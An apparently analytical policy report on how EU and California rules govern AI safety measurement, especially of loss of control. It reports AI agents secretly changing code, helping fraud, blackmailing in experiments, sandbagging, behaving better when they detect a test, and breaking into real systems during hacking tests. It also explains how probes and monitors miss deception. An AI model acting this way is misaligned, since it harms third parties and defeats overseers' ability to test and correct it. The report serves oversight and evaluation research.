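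OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service. If it removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions. To find the median response time for a main category, it takes the median of the sub-categories' medians without weighting them. If one sub-category had 10,000 reports with a median of 50 hours, and two others had ten reports each with medians of one hour and two hours, this method would give a median of two hours for the whole category.

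The DSA's moderation counts also have a more basic weakness as content metrics. They record what a company does after someone breaks its rules, whereas a chatbot's first safeguard is its training to refuse. Anthropic describes that training in its report but notes that these protections also apply to parts of Claude.ai outside the DSA. A model that refused every request for self-harm advice would leave nothing to remove, but a model that granted half of them could also produce a count of zero if no user reported the answers and no filter caught them.

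The counts also depend on whether anyone reads the complaints. Researchers from the campaign group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU form to report harmful content from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. In the DSA spreadsheet, a report that nobody read could look the same as one a moderator considered and rejected.

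ChatGPT will soon have more duties under the DSA. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, the first time it had put an AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*).

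ChatGPT will then have to publish moderation figures at least every six months instead of once a year. It must also assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors or to users' mental wellbeing, according to Euronext's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to adhere to EU's very large platform rules*. However, the rule requiring companies to break down their error rates by EU language applies to very large platforms, so it appears not to cover ChatGPT as a search engine.

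### Crisis referrals compared with circumvented oversight

The closest equivalent for alignment is SB 53's rules on internal use of AI models, which require developers to address circumvented oversight in their frameworks and send regular summaries to Cal OES.

| | SB 243: crisis referrals | SB 53: risk from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law name the number? | Yes, the referral notifications issued in the previous calendar year | No, it asks for a summary of assessments |
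| What is the unit? | One notification | None; a developer could count test runs, real incidents or nothing |
| Who defines success? | The operator, because the law sets no target | The developer, through the thresholds and methods in its own framework |
| Can two companies' figures be compared? | Only loosely, because their users and detection methods differ | Only if both happen to choose the same test |

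The two duties differ most on the first two points. To comply with SB 243, an operator must count referrals, even if its safety staff think the count is useless, whereas a frontier developer could comply with SB 53 using a carefully designed propensity evaluation or a few paragraphs of expert judgement.

On the other two points, SB 243 is hardly stricter. A legislature could write a similar rule for loss of control, such as one requiring a yearly count of the times a company's own AI agents bypassed a security control. But that count would have the same flaw as the referral count, because a company with good monitoring would catch and report more cases than one with poor monitoring.

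### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Florida had sued in June, and dozens of private suits were under way, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states allege that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves, reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violent attacks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents.

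Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states are suing under consumer-protection laws and also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT. This accusation bears most directly on measurement. To defend a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, OpenAI would want figures on how often ChatGPT gives them self-harm advice in long conversations or agrees with a user's delusions. The states would want the same figures to show what the company knew. That gives a company a reason to measure these harms, though it could also make staff reluctant to put bad results in writing.

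Outside testing also gives companies good reason to test their own protections first. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. In October, Common Sense Media said that some of these protections did not work as intended. OpenAI already publishes some child-safety counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American child-protection clearinghouse NCMEC in the first half of 2026.

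The states' lawsuit does not itself require OpenAI to publish a particular figure on a fixed schedule, and it puts no obligation on OpenAI's competitors. A settlement could create such a reporting duty for one company. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement, but those measures did not apply to other companies. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) reports that the states suing OpenAI want tougher safeguards too. If they also won a requirement to report regular figures on self-harm or delusions, OpenAI would have to keep producing them whether or not its safety team found them useful.

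In their suits, the states make claims about content and also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. This gives OpenAI a legal reason to keep records of loss of control too, although most of the allegations about ChatGPT's users concern what the chatbot tells them.

### Which laws entrench content metrics

Chatbot and platform laws largely entrench content metrics. California's SB 243 and the DSA specify numbers that companies must produce every year, and Oregon and Washington have already adopted California's count. The frontier laws don't entrench content metrics, because they specify no such numbers.

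Even the content laws mostly require counts of what companies do in response, such as referring a user to a hotline or removing a post. California lawmakers nearly required a count of how often a chatbot itself brings up suicide, which would have been more informative about the model, but they removed that requirement from the bill. A company that wants to know how often its model gives dangerous advice still has to design its own test.

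## How the rules govern model evaluations

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor SB 53 specifies a benchmark that a company must run, a score that its model must stay below or a minimum number of trials. The Code does set standards for test quality, so a company can breach it by testing badly. SB 53 has no such standards, but it requires large developers to follow the testing plans they publish.

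### What the Code requires of a test

Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for each systemic risk. The glossary defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, so copying a competitor's tests may not be enough. A recital allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

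The company chooses the methods. The Code's examples include benchmarks, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people), red-teaming (attacks by testers) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving, to study it). The company must also include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted.

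The evaluations assess a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu treats tests of both capabilities and propensities as compulsory, but the "and/or" lets a company argue that testing one of them is enough for a particular risk. That argument would be weak for loss of control, because the methods must suit the risk and the Code attributes loss of control partly to propensities such as misalignment and power-seeking.

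To estimate a model's risk, the company must do more than test it. Under Measure 3.3, it must work out how the model's abilities or tendencies could lead to harm, building on the scenarios it wrote earlier. Under Measure 3.4, it must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give this estimate as a percentage range and a sum in euros, or as a word such as "moderate".

Appendix 3 sets the standards for the tests themselves, starting with scientific rigour:

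- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test that the company ran. The glossary's examples include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity:** the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use.
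- **Reproducibility:** other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code doesn't define "large enough". These standards don't apply to the quicker tests a company runs during development, which the Code calls "lighter-touch" evaluations.

Next, a company's elicitation must at least match what the people in its misuse scenarios could manage. If a criminal group could plausibly fine-tune the model on hacking tasks, the company's testers should do so too. They must also give the model the kinds of tools it will have in normal use. The standard based on misuse scenarios doesn't help much with loss of control, where there may be no malicious person to match.

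The testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The Code suggests techniques such as fine-tuning, different prompts and more computing time per answer, but sets no standard for deciding whether a model has stopped sandbagging.

The more a company relies on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. If it argues that its model could help someone build a weapon but that filters prevent this, it has to test the filters by attacking them, including with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). If the model is too weak to help, the filters matter less.

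The testers need relevant expertise, shown for example by a doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years' experience. They also need enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. It also requires the Model Report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help the AI Office interpret a result, but they don't show how many trials the company should have run.

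### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

With two exceptions, independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management.

One exception applies if the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

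How often companies can use this exception will depend on who counts as qualified. In July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Strict scoring should improve the quality of outside testing, but it would leave fewer qualified evaluators and make it easier for a company to say it couldn't find one.

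The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no differences, such as in capabilities or propensities, that would materially increase the risk.

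The word "known" gives companies an incentive to test less. Suppose a new model scores the same as its predecessor on coding benchmarks but tampers with its tests more often. A company that measured the tampering might lose the exemption, because it would then know of the difference. The Code limits this problem by denying the exemption where there are other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased, but a company that tests less will usually have fewer such grounds.

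### How results become risk tiers

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define its risk tiers for the four specified risks in terms of capabilities. The company may add propensities or estimates of harm, but it cannot base a tier on those alone. It may use a different kind of criterion only for other systemic risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

This puts capability evaluations first even for loss of control, which is reasonable because a model that cannot get around its developer's monitoring is less dangerous whatever its tendencies. But a model that regularly evades monitoring falls in the same capability tier as an equally able one that never does.

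The company must also include a safety margin, whose size it sets, to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. If a tier begins at a score of 50% and the margin is ten points, the company should treat a model that scores 45% as having reached the tier.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must take steps such as adding safeguards or restricting release, then assess the risks again.

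Some companies' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow them to consider advancing a model's capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe model. Without limits on these clauses, each company could use its rivals' releases to justify its own. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

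Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies make value judgements about what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is too strong for the tiers, because signatories must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk. It is stronger for the decision to stop testing, which the Code doesn't single out.

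### SB 53's self-set thresholds

SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and tests, which they only have to describe in their frameworks. The law has no rules on elicitation, sandbagging or the validity of tests. Frameworks must also describe how developers use third parties in their assessments, but developers can comply without hiring an outside evaluator.

SB 53 comes closest to setting a quality standard in the first item on its list of framework topics, which requires a developer to describe how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body published a good test for loss of control, developers would need to address it, but SB 53 would not make them run it.

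SB 53 constrains companies mainly by requiring them to follow the frameworks they publish. This discourages precise promises, which are the most useful to outsiders, because vague ones are easier to keep.

The developer can also change its thresholds, as long as it publishes any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company whose model was about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, and the main consequence might be public criticism. Signatories of the Code can also revise their frameworks, but the new version must still be state-of-the-art, and the AI Office can demand corrective measures.

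SB 53 does not itself prohibit a developer from releasing a model that crosses a dangerous threshold. The developer has to withhold the model only if its framework commits it to doing so.

### METR's sample framework

Companies were using capability thresholds before either law required them, so both laws built on an existing practice that centred on capabilities. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, studied company safety policies in August 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every policy it studied used these thresholds, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

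METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to comply. METR based it mainly on the Code and added material for SB 53 in the November 2025 version. METR warns that the text may not fully comply with either and does not represent its own recommendations.

The sample's cyber tier, for example, has a measurable threshold. A model reaches it when, with proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The sample also includes trigger points for lighter tests, such as at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), after each stage of post-training and before the model gets new tools. The Code requires a company to choose and justify such trigger points but does not prescribe these.

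An earlier version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, based on the third draft of the Code, shows how much harder it is to write a tier for loss of control than one for weapons. Its weapons tier covers expert-level guidance that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people. It suggests three benchmarks: WMDP, which has sections on biology and chemistry; BioLP-bench, which covers laboratory protocols; and part of LAB-Bench, which covers biology research. METR cautions that these scores do not map clearly to real-world harm.

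For loss of control, the earlier version has two tiers. A model reaches the first tier if it roughly doubles the growth rate of effective compute, or effectively replaces entry-level machine-learning researchers at a fraction of the cost. Companies could look for this with benchmarks of AI research tasks, surveys of their own staff and the share of code that AI writes.

METR calls the second tier "deceptive alignment". A model reaches this tier if it has enough situational awareness and stealth to "meaningfully undermine human control while evading detection". Despite its name, the tier describes an ability, and its definition includes no number. To meet the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable, a company would have to define "meaningfully undermine" as something it could count.

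### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the Code and plans to release the model in California and the EU, so it must follow both regimes.

| Step | What the Code fixes | What SB 53 fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the risk | Biological weapons and loss of control are both compulsory | The risk must meet the definition of a catastrophic risk | The scenarios |
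| Designing tests | Rigorous, state-of-the-art methods with some open-ended testing | A published description of the approach | The tasks and number of trials |
| Eliciting ability | At least the level of relevant misusers and expected use, with precautions against sandbagging | Nothing | The tools, training and effort |
| Using outsiders | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | A description of how the developer uses third parties | The evaluators and, under SB 53, whether to use any |
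| Setting thresholds | Measurable capability tiers, including one not yet reached | A description of how the developer sets thresholds | The level of each threshold |
| Deciding | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | Follow the published framework | The margin and what counts as acceptable |

For biological misuse, the company begins with a multiple-choice test. The model does as well as experts, but this doesn't show whether it could help someone in a laboratory. The company therefore asks 60 volunteers with basic training to carry out a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. Half use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use only the web. Twelve of the 30 volunteers with the model succeed, compared with 6 of the 30 without it.

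The model appears to have doubled the success rate, but the study is small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference or tripled the success rate. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 13 to 27 points. The AI Office could object that 60 volunteers were too few, but the Code sets no target sample size for the company.

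The result also depends on where the company's tier begins. The model has reached a tier that begins at a doubling of the success rate. On the headline figure, it has not reached one that begins at a tripling, but the company would treat that tier as reached if its safety margin covered the whole confidence interval. The company then tests its filters and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

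The same study could support the company's assessment under SB 53. The multiple-choice test alone could also support it, if the company promised nothing more in its framework. But if the company promised a study with volunteers, it could not skip that study to save time.

To test for loss of control, the company writes a scenario in which one of its own coding agents disables the software that monitors it. To measure the ability, testers instruct the model to do this without being caught. It succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%, which is below the company's 10% tier. To measure the propensity, testers give the model 1,000 ordinary coding tasks in which it could access the monitor, and it never tampers with it.

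Zero cases of tampering in 1,000 trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, the company's agents would tamper about 3,000 times in a million such tasks. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

Suppose the model had tampered with the monitor in 50 of the 1,000 ordinary tasks. Its tier under the Code would not change, because the company defined the tier by ability alone. The company would still have to consider the finding when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and explain its reasoning to the AI Office. If it had run only the capability evaluation, it would not have had this finding to consider or explain.

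Under SB 53, the company might have run neither test. It could describe its approach to internal risks as a review by senior staff and then conduct that review. It could also argue that disabling a monitor was not a catastrophic risk.

The company chose its own thresholds for both risks, but the biological one is at least based on a natural comparison between people with and without the model. Loss of control has no such agreed comparison. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) observes that decision-makers lack a practical, shared understanding of the term, even though it appears in both SB 53 and the Code. Another company could set the same tier at 1% instead of 10%, and neither law specifies which is right.

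### EU work on loss-of-control tests

The AI Office does not appear to have published a loss-of-control test or threshold, but it is paying for work on both. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice includes a separate contract for loss of control, and contracts for the other three specified risks. The contractors are to hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and to develop evaluation tools that remain private to the Commission.

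*‘You should freak out’* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that METR, the testing company EquiStamp, and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, are among those working on loss of control. The Commission awarded the contracts for this work in late 2025. If the AI Office uses the resulting thresholds to judge companies' own tiers, the thresholds could become an unofficial standard.

Staff from the AI Office and the Commission's research centre, writing in a personal capacity with outside researchers, have also considered how much testing a regulator can reasonably demand. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose that a useful evaluation should be realistic, sensitive to meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They argue that if two evaluations are equally informative,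 a regulator should require only the less burdensome one.

Three tests measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which sections of code to examine, so a failure is reassuring but a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to a security expert's work, and CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities but appears to cost the most. A regulator might begin with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk.

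This approach works well for capabilities, because a model that fails an easy version of a task will probably fail the hard one. It is less suitable for propensities, because a model that behaves well in a simple, artificial test may have recognised that it was being tested. A good result is therefore weak evidence that further testing is unnecessary.

Closer access to companies might help independent evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff over an extended period. They might see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, which would let them compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in actual use. The workshop will consider what access evaluators need and when a company could delay or redact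 their findings.

### Comparable tests and up-to-date ones

The main argument for prescribing tests is that regulators could compare the results. They often can't now, even for biological risk, where the methods are more mature. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends changes to make the assessments more comparable.

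Even if the law named a benchmark, two companies could run the same hacking test and get different scores because one gave its model better tools or more time. A useful rule would also have to standardise elicitation methods, which become outdated as quickly as the test questions.

Tests also lose their value when most models pass them or when the questions leak into training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, though it can issue guidance in between. Benchmarks can become outdated sooner than that. Between two versions written in 2025, METR's sample cyber tier changed from attacks on the scale of a nation-state's operations to eight-hour hacking challenges.

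A "state of the art" requirement avoids this problem because companies must keep up with new methods without waiting for an amendment. But the company makes the first judgement about which method is best. For loss of control, even the best available method may be poor.

Private tests run by the Commission could be a good compromise. The AI Act lets the Commission run its own evaluations, so it could give every company's model the same tasks with the same elicitation, and replace tasks that were no longer useful. Keeping the tasks secret would help keep them out of training data, but it would also prevent outside researchers from checking their quality. Companies could continue to develop better tests alongside the Commission's. SB 53 sets up no equivalent programme, so California has to rely on the tests that developers choose.

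## Ways to measure loss of control and what they can show

A company that has to address loss of control can measure what its model can do without supervision and how it behaves when it can deceive people or resist correction. The company can also check whether the model can tell a test from real use, examine the model's internal activity, and count how often the model has already misbehaved. These measurements support different conclusions, and some are informative only if others give good results.

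### Capability for autonomous work and AI research

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is METR's time horizon. METR gives software tasks to people and models, times the people, and works out how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, its 50% time horizon is eight hours.

The result is less exact than it looks because METR treats the human times as known, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that no person finished. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them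 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 16 hours could really be 7 hours or 37. The trend is more trustworthy than any single model's score, because the doubling time (the time the horizon takes to double as new models come out) moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Models are also becoming too capable for the tests. In a June progress report, METR (2026) noted that AI agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. In this benchmark, agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code.

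AI research is a special case of autonomous work because a model that does much of a laboratory's research helps to build its own successors, and it could speed up development until staff can no longer check it properly. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a survey of its employees to argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey had too few respondents and answer options and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

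By August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show how capable they were. METR then made a closer assessment using extensive non-public data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

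Outsiders can't easily judge whether METR is right. In the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Once a model passes every available test, the company can no longer cite failure on an easier task as evidence of safety. It has to argue that the real task is harder than its tests, which is much less reassuring.

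### Propensity to deceive, sabotage or resist correction

A propensity evaluation usually measures the share of runs in which a model misbehaves, and the tester has to create the opportunity for it to do so. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested models from several companies as autonomous agents in high-stakes simulations. In some cases the agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Case studies like these show that a model can behave this way under some conditions, but they don't show how often it would in ordinary use, because the researchers chose scenarios likely to bring out the behaviour.

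A simple count also gives a trivial shortcut the same weight as a serious deception. METR's progress report instead places incidents on one scale for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed and another for how deceptive it was.

A notable propensity figure from 2026 came from a test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

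Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That interval applies only to repeated runs of the same kind of test, so it doesn't imply that Claude would break the rules one time in five for a programmer using it with its normal safeguards. Even so, the result refutes a claim that the model stays within its limits when a task gives it a reason to exceed them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and three similar ones on poor operational security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, so its measurements had detected these tendencies before the incidents came to light. But a company can't predict from a list of known tendencies when one of them will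 affect someone outside the laboratory.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A company will more often report that it tested for a behaviour many times and never saw it, like the hypothetical company whose coding agent never tampered with its monitor in 1,000 tasks. A short calculation gives the 0.3% upper limit on that agent's true rate of tampering.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

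*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.299% on its failure rate. The test result is therefore compatible with about 30,000 failures if people use the model 10 million times in similar circumstances.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
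|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But a company that wants to rule out more than ten failures in 10 million uses needs about 3 million clean trials.

Whether ten failures would be acceptable depends on how much damage a single failure can do. *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026) suggests that models could behave as intended on nearly every input and still pose a more than 10% risk of existential catastrophe because of their behavior on the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying in the same discussion, thinks most of the danger comes from models that consistently pursue large unintended goals. A thousand well-chosen trials could be quite informative if Cotton-Barratt is right, but they would provide little evidence about the rare failures that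 worry RohanS.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that every failure is detected. If a company gets its 1,000 trials by running 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, it has closer to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. If the software that grades the transcripts detects only one failure in five, 1,000 apparently clean trials give an upper bound of about 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

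### Awareness of being tested

The most damaging assumption is that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. To check this, researchers can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, or ask it to sort test transcripts from transcripts of real use.

Blackmail experiments that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025 show why it matters whether a model thinks it is being tested. They gave models a fictional office job, access to email and a reason to blackmail an employee. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, a tester who looked only at the second group would have thought the model much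 safer.

If the model recognises 90% of the 1,000 clean trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 provide information about real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3%, which allows 300,000 failures in 10 million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no upper bound. A model that would misbehave in half of its real tasks would then produce the same clean record as one that never would, even with a million more trials of the same kind.

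The company doesn't know what share of its tests the model recognises. Counting the times a model mentions a test gives a minimum, because a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it. Models may also recognise the most important tests most often, since a scenario in which an AI could seize control of a company looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet.

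This problem can arise even if a model isn't plotting anything, because it may have learned in training that certain kinds of scenario call for extra caution. Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the three other incidents that Anthropic blamed on the same causes, and a fourth that it found later, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to real systems, and it entered systems belonging to other people. Bad behaviour in an apparent simulation may therefore overstate how badly a model would act if it knew that real people were affected.

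### Evidence from a model's internal activity

Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, as well as its writing. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, record the activations for each, and find a weighted sum of those numbers that tends to be higher for deceptive answers. They then test the probe on new answers and count how many deceptive ones it catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags.

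*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites a study in which such probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. That is an excellent laboratory result, but harder to use when deception is rare. If a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of those but also flags about 10,000 honest answers. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers is deceptive, so the company needs another way to find the deceptive ones among them.

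A harder problem is that researchers need examples of deception to build the probe. They can instruct or train a model to deceive, but they have no labelled examples of undiscovered deception. A probe that detects the deception they produced may miss deception that arises without their knowledge.

Researchers have also trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. These "activation oracles" can be poor at detecting traits of the model they were built from, according to *Alignment and Control* (2026), from the newsletter MINT Research. Fornasiere and colleagues built one oracle from a model with a fixation on Italian food and another from a model with a fixation on military submarines. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation but poor at detecting its own. The same thing happened with 20 models that each had a secret word.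 A company's obvious choice is to build an oracle from the model under investigation, but that oracle could share the flaw it is supposed to find.

Internal evidence can still add to behavioural tests. Seth and Sankarapu describe a game in which researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and teams of auditors tried to discover it. The teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without them, but that team also lacked access to data, so the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed. For now, signs of a problem inside a model are a good reason to investigate it, but finding none is only modest evidence that nothing is wrong.

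### Records of misbehaviour

Companies can also search records of what their models have already done. The largest published search so far came after Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The company then discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth.

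Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious or worse.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million, but this should not be presented as the model's rate of misbehaviour. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to break into anything outside the company. In AISI's test runs, which Anthropic's search did not cover, the model always had the opportunity, and the rate was 9 in 43. A useful record therefore has to count opportunities as well as incidents.

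The count is also a minimum. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its second relied on Claude to judge the behaviour of other Claude models. Using Claude seems reasonable for a search on this scale, but if it shares a blind spot with the model it is reviewing, having it read more transcripts won't reveal the incidents it misses for that reason.

Records of employees' everyday use of a model avoid some of the problems with testing because the work is real. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate inside a company without its permission. A company that finds no rogue deployment learns something from that result only if its monitoring covers the places where agents work and would detect one.

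### The argument against relying on behavioural tests

Seth and Sankarapu, of the research group Lexsi Labs, argue from these weaknesses that tests of a model's outputs, however well designed, cannot verify that the model has no hidden objectives, that it will resist the early stages of loss of control, or that its most dangerous capabilities stay below a limit. Their central argument is that a model with no hidden objective and a model that suppresses its objective whenever someone tests it produce the same test results, so the company can't tell from those results which one it has built.

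They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reliably check it, or if what the company observed doesn't justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They also accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for assessing bias and robustness, and for showing that a model has a particular capability. Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder, since the model may have held back or the testers may have failed to draw the capability out.

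The paper then applies this to 21 laws, treaties and voluntary commitments, comparing the access an evaluator would need to check each one's safety claims with the access independent evaluators usually have. It calls the difference the "audit gap". It rates Article 55 of the AI Act amber, which means that better access arrangements could close the gap. It rates SB 53 red because checking claims about catastrophic risk would take a kind of access that evaluators don't currently have. The paper predicts that the gap will last, because commercial speed, national competition and the convenience of simple tests all favour behavioural evidence. Once regulators accept that evidence, the next law is likely to allow it too.

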